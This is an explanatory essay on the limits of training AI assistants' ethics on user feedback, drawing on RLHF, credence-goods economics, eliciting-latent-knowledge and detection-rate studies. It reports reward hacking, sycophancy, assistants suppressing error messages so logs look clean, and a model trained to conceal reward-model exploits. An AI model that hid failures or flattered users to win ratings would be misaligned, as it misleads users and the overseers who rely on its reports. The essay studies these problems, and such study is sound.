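# The errors users cannot see, and the limits of learning ethics from corrections

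## What a correction teaches, and what silence teaches

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on how people react to their outputs. A *correction* is any user reaction that marks an output as wrong, whether a thumbs-down, a complaint, an edit, a reversal or a request to do the job again. Corrections cost little to collect and come from people who know what they wanted, but users can correct only the faults they notice.

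Suppose a woman asks an assistant to put her travel expenses in a table and gets three paragraphs of prose. She sees the fault immediately, asks again for a table, and gets one. The next day she describes a colleague who left her off an email to a client, and asks whether the colleague is undermining her. The assistant answers that she has every reason to feel hurt and that the colleague is probably threatened by her talent. Their manager had actually asked the colleague to keep the list of recipients short. The answer is wrong, and unfair to a colleague who was not there to reply, but the woman has no way of finding that out, and she liked the answer. She thanks the assistant or closes the window without correcting it.

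The missing table is a lapse of skill, while the verdict on the colleague is a *value failure*, meaning behaviour that is dishonest, unfair or harmful. How much ethics an AI can learn from corrections depends on how many value failures are as easy to see as the missing table, and how many are as hard to see as the one involving the manager's request.

### How a reaction becomes training

The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of people, rate highly. In its simple form, a person sees two outputs and picks the better one. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual assumption about that choice. If the two outputs are worth *a* and *b* to the person, they pick the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), leaving out a constant for how consistent the person is.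 They pick each of two equal outputs half the time, and an output worth one unit more than the other about 73% of the time. With enough choices, a program can use the formula in reverse to recover the gaps in value.

People cannot rate every output that training requires, so developers train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict human ratings. The reward model scores the assistant's answers, and the training algorithm shifts the assistant towards answers that score well.

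Most of the ratings behind this have been *annotator feedback*, meaning judgements by people paid to rate outputs, usually with guidelines and a time limit. *User feedback* is the reactions of people using a product for their own purposes. An annotator has no stake in the expenses, whereas a user knows exactly which table she wanted but follows no guidelines and reacts only when she feels like it.

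In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users would put a heart on a message from Meta's chatbot. They used a million messages, each labelled 1 if the user had left a heart and 0 if not. They then trained an assistant against this model and two others, for helpfulness and safety, which were based on annotators' judgements. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell in offline tests. When hearts were weighted too heavily, the assistant also began ending messages with "Bye! Sending Love!", since users often leave a heart when a conversation closes warmly. This is an example of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

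A typed reply gives a developer more information than a heart reaction does. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts negative follow-ups into four types: the user rephrases the request, points out that the answer was wrong, points out the error and explains how to fix it, or asks for something missing. A developer can have a model use the follow-up to rewrite the original answer, then train on the rewrite.

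Researchers disagree about how much the follow-up adds. Liu and colleagues got mixed results from training on it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) defend its value with a cleaner test in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They had a large model plant an error in good answers, for instance by swapping a cause with its effect, and then asked the same model and a smaller one to improve the result with or without a user-style comment. The smaller model repaired 77.9% of the errors with the comment and 42.7% without it, while the larger model repaired 95.6% with it and 86.3% without. Real conversations showed similar gains, though the automatic grading there agreed only weakly with human annotators. So a correction can supply something the model lacks. But in the planted-error test, the model that planted each error also wrote the comment on it. The test therefore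 measures how much a correction helps once someone has found the error, but not how often anyone would find it.

### Five conditions

Between an error and its correction in training stand five conditions:

1. The error leaves a trace the user can see.
2. The user recognises it as wrong.
3. The user minds.
4. The user reports it.
5. The report reaches training.

The chances multiply, so if each of the five conditions holds nine times in ten, given the ones before it, 59% of errors get through. If any one condition never holds, no errors get through.

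The fourth condition is the easiest to measure, and it often fails. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analyzed nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers using an in-house coding assistant. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Negative wording in their next message was far more common, at about 7% of turns. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed ChatGPT users. Of those who explained why they had not submitted feedback, 34.6% had not known they could, and 26.9% lacked the time or interest.

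Some reports also fail the fifth condition, sometimes for good reason. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to screen real corrections, it classified only 47.9% as applying to everyone asking the same question. Someone who wants a pasta recipe made vegan is expressing a taste, and a developer who trained on that correction would make the recipe worse for others.

A more prominent button, or software that detects annoyance in ordinary messages, can improve the last two conditions but not the first two. ChatGPT users, as Lang and colleagues point out, rate answers drawn from web pages they have not seen, and neither change would show them those pages.

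### Errors seen at once, after use, or never

Economists found the same problem when they studied shopping. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which a buyer can inspect before paying, from experience goods, whose quality shows only in use. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer) gives clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added *credence goods*, whose quality is hard to judge even after use. Car repair is the standard example. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) explains that the customer can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new engine.

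AI errors fall into the same categories. The missing table is a search error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' test includes an experience error, a database command for deleting inactive accounts that omits the clause limiting it to those accounts. The command looks correct but deletes every account. The user finds out when she runs it, so her correction comes late, if she returns to the conversation at all. The verdict on the colleague is a credence error.

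An error's class depends on the user as well as the error. A database engineer would spot the missing clause at a glance. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. One natural reading is that patients who can check a diagnosis get fewer operations they do not need. The same review opens with the folk advice to ask a mechanic to leave the old part in the boot of the car. That gives the customer a trace of the repair, which helps if she can tell a worn part from a sound one.

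The comparison is inexact in one respect. A customer who pays for a needless engine loses her own money, and might one day get suspicious. When an assistant misjudges an absent colleague, it harms a *third party*, a person affected by the output who takes no part in the conversation.

### What ten silent uses are worth

Suppose a developer starts with even odds that some habit of the assistant is wrong. If it is wrong, there is a probability *r* that a user notices and reports the error in a single use, so the probability of silence is 1 − *r*. We assume for now that nobody complains about good behaviour, which makes silence certain if the habit is fine. By Bayes' rule, each silent use multiplies the odds that the habit is wrong by 1 − *r*, and ten silent uses multiply them by (1 − *r*)^10.

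| Chance *r* of a report per use | Odds multiplied by, after 10 silent uses | Chance the habit is wrong, after 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.028 | about 3% | practically 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.904 | about 47% | about 27% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

At *r* = 0.01, each silence is weak evidence, but a product with many users can accumulate enough of it to matter. About 355 silent uses provide as much evidence as ten at *r* = 0.3. At *r* = 0, silence provides no evidence, however many uses there are. The greater danger is getting *r* wrong. If a learner assumes 0.3 when the truth is 0, its error grows with more data. After ten silences it is 97% confident of approval, and after a hundred it is nearly certain, when it should have stayed at 50%.

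Silence is even weaker evidence for two reasons. First, the formula treats the ten uses as independent, but ten uses by one person are not. If three users in ten always catch the error and the other seven never can, the average *r* is still 0.3, but ten silent uses by a single user leave a 41% chance that the habit is wrong. Second, users may complain about good behaviour. Nam and colleagues note that a correct answer may frustrate a user who does not understand it. If such complaints occur at a rate *f*, each silence multiplies the odds that the habit is wrong by (1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*). Once *f* is larger than *r*, silence becomes evidence against the habit and a complaint becomes evidence for it. A learner would face this problem if honest answers annoyed users more than flattering ones.

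A learner can get information from silence when it knows how its teacher uses it. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues asked people to train an animated dog to chase rats. Of the participants, 125 mostly rewarded right moves and ignored wrong ones, 93 responded to both, and only 6 mostly punished wrong moves and ignored right ones. When a trainer only rewards, silence means the dog got it wrong. An algorithm that worked out each trainer's habit reached perfect behaviour in 50% of sessions, against 23% for a version that assumed every trainer responded to both. But to work out the habit, the algorithm needed situations where it already knew the right move. For an error that no user can see, someone other than the users would have to supply those situations.

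*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) reports a Pac-Man experiment in which 26 teachers were silent 30% of the time. Reading the silence as approval improved the learner's play, even with teachers who had been told it would count as criticism. This is weak evidence that "no news is good news", because the recorded moves were already better than random, so treating them as good would have helped whatever the teachers meant. The teacher could also see the whole board in both games.

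Chat systems have no agreed way to interpret silence. Han and colleagues give a 0 to every message without a heart, which covers about 99.9% of them. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) uses a prompt that has a model classify users' replies. The prompt lists simply moving on as a sign of positive feedback, though it also instructs the model to lean negative on neutral wording. Neither rule accounts for whether the user could have seen a fault. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) puts explicit praise at 1.25% of user messages. Praise is rare because satisfied users often just leave, but misled users leave too.

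### Wrongs that please the person judging

Ethics is hard to learn this way because many wrongs please the person who gives the feedback. One obvious example is *sycophancy*, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests, which led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update in 2025 that users had liked. The third condition fails here because the user may see everything and not mind. Suppose users put a heart on two in a thousand flattering verdicts and one in a thousand fair ones. A learner that treats hearts as a mark of quality will then prefer flattering verdicts, and more hearts will only strengthen that preference.

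Real feedback shows signs of this. Liu and colleagues found that prompts leading to praise were slightly more toxic than random prompts, and when they read the cases, they saw users praising the model for complying with improper requests. At Meta, the model that predicted heart reactions sometimes gave correct refusals lower scores. Han and colleagues tried filtering the training data, but this helped only marginally, and they left the problem to the separate safety reward.

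That safety reward came from annotators, who have guidelines and no quarrel with the colleague, but they would still have only the woman's account of the email. Researchers use *scalable oversight* to mean methods, usually AI-assisted, for judging work that people cannot reliably judge alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, prefer "amplified oversight", and warn that feedback from judges who lack the ability to assess the work can reward behaviour that only looks good. AI judges also have blind spots. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the planted errors that their larger model could repair only with a user's comment, and showed an AI judge the repaired and unrepaired answers side by side. It preferred the repaired answer 54.6% of the time, even though all the evidence of the errors was in front of it. In the case of the email, the manager's request appears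 nowhere in the conversation, so an AI judge would have the same one-sided story as the assistant.

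## The user who sees only the assistant's report

When an assistant installs software, it runs commands on a computer, and the user reads a log of the results. If the assistant adds a short suffix to a command, the computer discards any error messages, so the log looks cleaner even though installations fail as often as before.

Lang and colleagues built a mathematical model of feedback around this example. They study *partial observability*, in which a judge sees only part of what the AI did or caused. People can correct an error only if it leaves a visible trace, and here the assistant controls whether it does.

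### What training maximises

The model has four parts:

- The *true course of events*, *s*, is everything that happened, including any error the assistant suppressed. Its value to a user who knew all of it is *G*(*s*).
- The *observation*, *O*(*s*), is the log. Different courses of events can leave the same log.
- The *belief*, *B*(*s′* | *o*), is the probability the user gives to each possible course of events *s′* after reading log *o*. The user may reach it carefully or carelessly.
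- The *apparent value* of what happened is the average of *G*(*s′*) over everything the user thinks may have happened, weighted by those probabilities.

When users compare two logs, their choices follow the comparison formula in the previous section, with apparent values replacing true ones. The standard training algorithm assumes that users saw everything, so it treats their rating of a log as a rating of the events behind it. With unlimited comparisons, it learns the apparent value exactly, up to a constant. Training then maximises the average apparent value, which Lang and colleagues write as *J*_obs, rather than the average true value, *J*, which the developer wanted.

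Suppose an installation succeeds 60% of the time. A success prints a confirmation, which the user rates 1, and the user rates a visible failure 0. They rate a blank log 0.8, because they think there is an 80% chance that the program installed quietly.

| Assistant's habit | Rating after a success (60%) | Rating after a failure (40%) | Average rating | Software works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves errors in the log | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 60% |
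| Suppresses errors | 1 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 60% |

Training on these ratings favours the assistant that suppresses errors. The extra 0.32 comes entirely from the user's mistake about blank logs, since every blank log this assistant produces is a failure.

Mild suspicion does not remove the incentive, because the assistant benefits from hiding a failure as long as the user rates a blank log higher than a visible failure. Suppose a hidden failure is worth −0.1, since the user wastes time before discovering it. A user who takes this into account rates the blank log 0.78, and hiding still earns 0.912. The assistant stops benefiting only when the user is more than 91% sure that a blank log means a hidden failure. In Lang and colleagues' version, a blank log may also mean that the assistant never tried. A failure lowers the score by 5 units and hiding it lowers the score by a further *r*, so the assistant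 benefits from hiding until the user's probability that a blank log means a hidden failure passes 5/(5 + *r*), which is 83% for *r* = 1 and 50% for *r* = 5. When they trained a simulated assistant on such feedback, it switched from hiding to open logging exactly at the threshold given by this formula.

A user who knew that this assistant suppresses errors would rate its blank logs as failures, so suppressing errors would no longer give it an advantage. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that if the user reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the assistant behaves, average apparent value equals average true value. But few users know an assistant that well, and each round of training changes how it behaves.

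### Looking better than the facts, and paying to look good

The *overestimation error* is the amount by which apparent value exceeds true value, and the *underestimation error* is the amount by which it falls short. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two faults, each relative to the assistant that would serve the user best. An assistant shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and average apparent value are both higher. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and average true value are both lower, which means that it gives up too much true value to look good.

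Their theorem compares an assistant that is best by true value with one that is best by apparent value, where neither is best by the other's standard. If each course of events always produces the same log, the assistant with the best appearance must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof rests on an identity that holds for every assistant, taking averages throughout:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

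Of the two assistants, the one that looks best has the higher apparent value and the lower true value. Overestimation minus underestimation must therefore be larger for that assistant, so it must have more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation combined with higher apparent value is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation combined with lower true value is called overjustification.

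In the example with the −0.1 penalty, the open assistant's true and apparent values are both 0.6. The assistant that suppresses errors has a true value of 0.56 and an overestimation error of 0.352, for an apparent value of 0.912. This can happen without anyone intending it. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive because it systematically produces false beliefs in pursuit of something other than truth.

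Overjustification appears when the user is very suspicious. In one case from Lang and colleagues, an optional installation has a 10% chance of working, and the user is 90% sure that a missing message hides a failure. Stopping before the attempt is worth 1 unit, and trying openly is worth −2.5 on average, so a good assistant stops. But stopping leaves no message, so this user suspects a hidden failure and values it at −4.4. Training therefore favours the attempt, even though it is actually worth 3.5 units less than stopping. In another case, the assistant prints a long log to prove that it succeeded, although the user would rather not read one. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

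Telling users to be more sceptical therefore has a drawback. Trusting users reward an assistant for hiding its errors, but distrustful users reward it for making a show of being careful. Similarly, a user on guard against flattery might teach an assistant to add unfounded criticism.

The theorem describes the outcome of training with unlimited data, so it doesn't estimate how much deception a real product contains. But most of its assumptions favor the training method. Real users are less consistent than the formula for comparisons implies, and Lang and colleagues expect practical problems to be at least as bad. The result also applies to direct preference optimization, a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

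### When knowing what the user believed repairs the inference

Part of the trouble is that the developer assumes the user saw everything. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand. They sometimes praised the hand because they thought it had grasped a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. A developer who knows they believed this can treat the praise as approval of grasping, and train the robot to grasp.

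The same method works for the blank log. The user rates it 0.78 and thinks there is an 80% chance of a quiet success and a 20% chance of a hidden failure. If a quiet success is worth 1, like an announced one, then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × *y* = 0.78, where *y* is the value of a hidden failure. This gives *y* = −0.1, so the developer has learned how the user values hidden failures even though the user has never caught one.

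But this depended on knowing the value of a quiet success. Without it, the equation has two unknowns. It holds if a quiet success is worth 1 and a hidden failure −0.1, but also if a quiet success is worth 0.725 and a hidden failure 1, which would make hiding a failure as good as announcing a success. More ratings of blank logs will not show which pair is correct. Lang and colleagues use the term *ambiguity* for the set of changes to the user's values that would leave the apparent value of every log the same.

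In the main example, a successful installation prints the same confirmation whether or not the assistant had switched error messages off. Both versions are actually worth 11 units. If the user thinks them equally likely, values of 21 with the messages off and 1 with them on fit the feedback just as well, because they also average 11. An assistant trained on those values would switch the messages off. The example with the long log doesn't have this ambiguity, because the stages of work behind the unclear log also occur in logs that can mean only one thing, and ratings of those logs determine the remaining values.

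Lang and colleagues tried both methods on four simulated cases. The standard method chose the wrong action in all four, while the method that used the user's beliefs chose the right one in three. Ambiguity explains the second method's one failure, but it was also present in one of the successes, which they attribute to luck. They also constructed a case in which some values that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the user's beliefs.

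Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or contains a security hole, because real users do not assign probabilities to every sequence of commands. An evaluator's rating is then the sum of the features they think are present, each weighted by how much they like it.

Suppose an evaluator misses a security hole in a valid piece of code and rates it 1. If they never notice a hole in any other code, their ratings contain no information about holes, and even a set of values that *rewards* security holes fits all their feedback. Now suppose they notice the hole in a similar piece of code and rate it −4. The difference shows that they value a hole at −5. A developer who knows the evaluator missed the first hole can lower that rating to −4 as well.

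So feedback does not have to be right every time. But without other knowledge of the evaluator's values, the developer can be sure of recovering them only if, for every bad feature that can occur, the evaluator sometimes believes it is present. This holds for a kind of lie that users occasionally catch, but not for a wrong that no user ever notices, as in the calculation on silence where the chance of a report was zero. The repair also requires the developer to know that the missed hole exists, and the evaluator cannot tell them.

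Lang and Forré suggest getting this knowledge from a capable AI model. A developer would have the model read only what the evaluator saw, then fit a simple formula that predicts the evaluator's ratings from the model's internal activity. The developer would then apply the same formula while the model reads the full record. If the model represents a security hole the same way whether or not people notice it, a formula fitted to ratings of noticed holes should also work for unnoticed ones.

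When evaluators see everything but don't understand it, the model has to read the record as they would. Lang and Forré propose telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, weaker version of it. They call this the most speculative part of the plan and ran no experiments on it.

### The cost of a wrong picture of the user

No developer will know exactly what users believe. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how much errors about users' beliefs matter when a program infers people's values from their actions.

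Their first, discouraging result concerns tasks where actions vary continuously. For any record of behaviour and any margin of error, however small, a person could differ from the developer's model by less than that margin in every situation and still have values far from the ones the program infers. But to construct such a person, Hong and colleagues had to change behaviour at exactly the actions in the record, and real people are unlikely to differ from a model in such a contrived way.

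The second result assumes that behaviour responds smoothly to values. Roughly, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla just because chocolate gets better. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the inferred values is at most 2/*c* times the average gap between the model and the person's behaviour, where *c* measures how strongly behaviour depends on values.

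They also tested this with ten people who steered a simulated spacecraft towards a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash early, so a program designed for skilled pilots would infer the wrong landing target. The inferred target got closer to the real one as the program's model of the pilot became more like the real players.

A mistake about what people can see is harder to dismiss as small. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that wrongly making the standard assumption that people are roughly rational damaged inferences about what they want far more than their irrationality did. One of their simulated people can see only a few steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward, unaware of a larger one further off. A program that assumes the person saw both will conclude that they place little value on the distant reward. A developer makes the same mistake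 by treating a user's praise for a blank log as approval of a failure the log didn't show.

The reassuring results also don't cover ambiguous cases. Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of values best explains the behaviour. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors about beliefs cause only small errors about values, but only when there is no ambiguity. A better model of users can therefore improve what a developer learns about wrongs that users sometimes notice, but if nobody ever notices a wrong, the developer has to hope that the AI generalises from the wrongs people do notice.

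### Two reporters that agree wherever anyone can check

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, examines this hope through a thought experiment. An AI runs the SmartVault, a building full of cameras and machinery that guards a diamond. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, people judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a plan whose video looks good. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. Its video would still look perfect.

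The AI predicted that video correctly, so it must in some sense represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a part of the system trained to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where people know the answer. For instance, they could let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy and obvious, and hope that the reporter still answers truthfully when the plans get harder.

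Two different reporters would pass this training. The *direct translator* puts what the AI represents about the vault into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person who watched the video would believe and reports that.

| What happened | What people conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A clumsy thief took it | Gone | Gone | Gone |
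| A thief took it and fooled the camera | Safe | Gone | Safe |

The training cases resemble the first two rows, where both reporters get perfect scores. Their answers differ only in the last row, which people would label wrongly. If such a case gets into the training data, the direct translator scores worse than the human simulator, which reproduces people's mistakes.

User feedback on an ordinary assistant has the same structure. The rules "say what is true" and "say what the user will take to be true" lead to the same answers whenever the user judges correctly, so correcting a lie the user can see supports both equally. When a user approves a falsehood or marks a true answer as wrong, the feedback supports the second rule over the first.

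A developer could try to make training favor the direct translator. A human simulator would say "safe" after every good-looking video, so one proposal rewards reporters whose answers are harder to predict. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the answers a person would find possible, so its answers would vary without tracking the truth.

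Counterexamples of this kind show what could happen, and Christiano and colleagues look for a method that works even in the worst case. They find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn to translate directly, because the AI must already understand the vault to predict the video. *What Values May an AI Learn?*, a forum essay, argues the opposite for a simplified chatbot trained on human ratings. To predict replies, the chatbot must already model both the truth and the user's beliefs. Matching its answers to the user's beliefs is about as simple as matching them to the truth, and it earns better ratings. The essay adds that today's language models mostly behave well, probably in part because they start from human writing.

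More data may not solve this problem either. In the forum dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant suggests that an AI trained on a trillion varied examples of happy situations might have no important way left to misunderstand happiness. The other replies that the AI would probably learn the concept, with hardly any need for labels, but that training on ratings could still lead it to pursue high ratings instead of happiness.

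*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes *truthful* answers, which are true, from *honest* answers, which match what the system believes. Developers can reward true answers when they know the truth, but they cannot directly reward honesty because they have no direct access to the system's beliefs. The paper proves that a sufficiently capable and well-informed system is truthful whenever it is honest. Even so, rewarding true answers in training may produce a system that is dishonest in other situations.

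### How people go beyond their examples

People also learn right and wrong from limited examples. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) uses the *size principle* to explain how far they extend those examples: when several rules fit, the narrowest is the most likely.

May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, uses dice as an illustration. A friend has dice with six to ten sides, picks one at random and rolls it twelve times, and every roll comes up below six. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but each roll is 10/6 times as likely with the six-sided die as with the ten-sided one. After twelve rolls, the odds favour the six-sided die over the ten-sided one by (10/6)^12, or about 460 to 1.

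The same arithmetic applies to rules. Suppose a learner is choosing between "do not cause this harm" and "do not cause it or let it happen", and the wider rule covers twice as many kinds of case. Each example of someone causing the harm doubles the odds of the narrower rule, so three examples raise even odds to 8 to 1. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the experiments, describes people doing this. Participants who saw violations where an action caused a bad outcome extended the rule to other harmful actions, but not to failures to prevent harm.

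A single example was enough for people to infer a rule about actions, although by the size principle it should only have doubled the odds. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that experience explains the rest of the effect, because most of the rules people have met concern actions and they expect the next one to as well.

This is a discouraging precedent for learning from corrections. Suppose there are twenty equally common forms of dishonesty and users can spot five of them, so every correction concerns one of those five. By the size principle, each correction multiplies the odds of "avoid these five" over "avoid all twenty" by four. After ten corrections, the odds favor the narrow rule by about a million to one.

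That conclusion wrongly treats each correction as a random draw from everything the rule forbids. Users would correct only the five visible forms whichever rule was right, so a learner that knows this gets no evidence favoring one rule over the other. How it treats the other fifteen forms then depends on its prior expectations, which for a language model come largely from human writing.

Children learn from the rules adults tell them as well as from corrections. But as May points out, this evidence consists mainly of what parents or society regard as a violation, which may be a poor guide to ethics. May also doubts that statistical learning explains how adults come to reject what they were taught. Many Americans changed their minds about gay people without needing to be corrected. After someone they loved came out, they could no longer reconcile the respect they already had for that person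 with their disapproval of other gay people.

### Training on what people can check

Researchers have tested whether AI models extend what they learn in a similar way, usually by training them on easy problems and testing them on hard ones. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and found that the strong models often outperformed the weaker ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which models trained on easy problems often did about as well on hard problems in the same field as models trained on hard ones. In another 2024 study, a reward model could generalize from easy problems to hard ones even when the model producing the answers did not.

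The 2025 paper's own experiments were less encouraging. Training on only easy or only hard problems carried over to other difficulty levels to a limited extent. The paper used AI models to measure each problem's difficulty, which may explain some of the disagreement.

*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) measures the gap for a *verifier*, a model trained to judge whether an answer is right. Another model produced several answers to each geometry problem. On hard problems, choosing the most common answer gave 42.9% accuracy. A verifier trained only on easy and medium problems raised this to 46.2%, and one also trained on hard problems raised it to 53.4%. Training without hard problems therefore gave about a third of the gain from training on all three levels. A much larger model with no special training reached 47.3%, so size did not make up for the missing examples.

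These tests may also make the methods look more reliable than they are. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out that in the usual datasets, no feature is more prominent than truth, true and false cases are equally common, and the model can answer every question definitely. They built datasets that each lacked one of these properties and tried a range of methods, including some that use no human labels. No method worked reliably when any of the properties was missing, and combining methods helped only in part. Real user feedback is likely to lack all three. Whether an answer pleases the user may be more prominent than whether it is true, corrections are rare, and many moral questions have no agreed answer.

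Hidden wrongs also differ from hard problems. The geometry verifier learned from correct labels on easier problems and had difficulty extending them to harder ones. When users approve of a lie, the labels themselves are wrong, and a model can learn to predict these errors. Poor results on hard problems are therefore a bad sign for hidden wrongs, but good results would be only weak reassurance.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model with evaluators who differ in what they can see, and telling it how good the oversight is in each case, from poor to good. In use, the developer asks the model to behave as it would under an ideal evaluator. The paper bases this on evidence that models often have relevant knowledge before they express it. For example, they can estimate whether their own answers are right, and researchers have found patterns related to truth in their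 internal activity. But nobody can supply training examples from an ideal evaluator, so the model still has to generalise from examples supplied by weaker evaluators.

The most hopeful result comes from *Split Personality Training* (2026), in which researchers trained a second, honest persona into a model and used a special piece of text to switch it on. They tested the method on a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit fictional biases in reward models and to conceal this. The honest persona detected the hidden behaviour with 96% accuracy. When the researchers switched it on in an empty conversation and told it to talk about itself, it often admitted to the biases and listed specific tricks, although nobody had trained it to do that.

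The paper argues that surface clues alone cannot explain the result, because an outside observer could not see these biases. It accepts that the persona probably took some shortcuts, because another model wrote its training data. The researchers could measure the accuracy only because they knew what Anthropic had hidden.

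## What people notice when they use AI unaided

How far a model must generalise beyond its corrections depends on how many errors its users catch, and which ones. The *detection rate* is the share of errors that a person notices. Measuring it requires knowing where the errors are, so researchers usually plant them or pick questions that a model reliably gets wrong.

### Wrong answers about films

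In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people across five experiments six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the cartoon *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which almost always got these questions wrong.

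In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also scored the answers. Among participants who earned nothing for accuracy, those without the AI got 27.5% right and those with it got 9.2% right. One of these experiments asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The average was 30 without the AI and 76 with it.

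The number of right answers fell by about two-thirds when people used the AI. Guessing where they would otherwise have said "I don't know" can't explain this, because it would have added wrong answers without reducing the right ones. Some participants must have taken the AI's answer even though they knew the right one or could have worked it out, and these are the people best placed to correct the AI.

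Financial incentives helped a little. When people earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, they consulted the AI less often, and those with access to it got 14% to 17% right. Paid participants without access still did much better, getting 27% to 33% right. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically beside each question, as it does in many search engines, and the results were much the same.

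Marcoccia and colleagues chose the questions and the model so that the AI would make errors. They needed bad advice to test whether people would defer to it, because following good advice is sensible. The drop in accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2% is therefore not an estimate of how AI affects accuracy in general. In July 2026 the researchers asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the same questions. All three failed on the hardest question, about the car a character drives in an Italian comedy, but were often right on the others. People advised by one of these models would probably have done better than people with no AI.

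The experiments show what people tend to do with a wrong answer. A newer model's errors might be harder to catch. On the question about the car, Claude named the wrong Toyota and cited an online database of cars in films. But nobody has tested whether people would say "I don't know" as rarely with an AI that is usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues also used only one kind of question and did not record whether participants looked anything up.

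### What people say about checking

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, and 70% thought that AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. They also asked an open question about whether, why and how people check the output. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do. A quarter described comparing the output with other sources, such as search engines and websites.

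People may overstate how much they check AI output because checking sounds responsible. But even if their answers are accurate, they are consistent with users catching few errors. Eleven percent of respondents said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they know. Someone who checks for that reason already suspects an error. Kelley and colleagues warn that such users may skip checking when the output contains only errors that are hard to spot. Other respondents said they stopped checking as they came to trust the AI, or that checking would defeat the purpose of saving time.

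Users also need something to check an answer against. They can look up the colour of a cartoon turtle, but a search engine has no record of why a colleague left someone off an email.

### Experts who had a warning

A better test would use people who know the subject, have a reason to look for errors and have already formed their own opinion. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) came close to this with an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored twelve videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, along with a warning that the AI could be wrong and that they should verify its scores, not copy them. The researchers did not tell them that some of the scores had been altered by at least two points.

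The experts rated their agreement with each AI score from 1 to 5. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as catching an error, they caught 44% of the 26 planted errors that the researchers judged valid. They also gave a 1 or 2 to 10% of the correct scores. The detection rate fell as the errors got smaller, from 55% when the planted score was four points off to 41% at three points and 29% at two.

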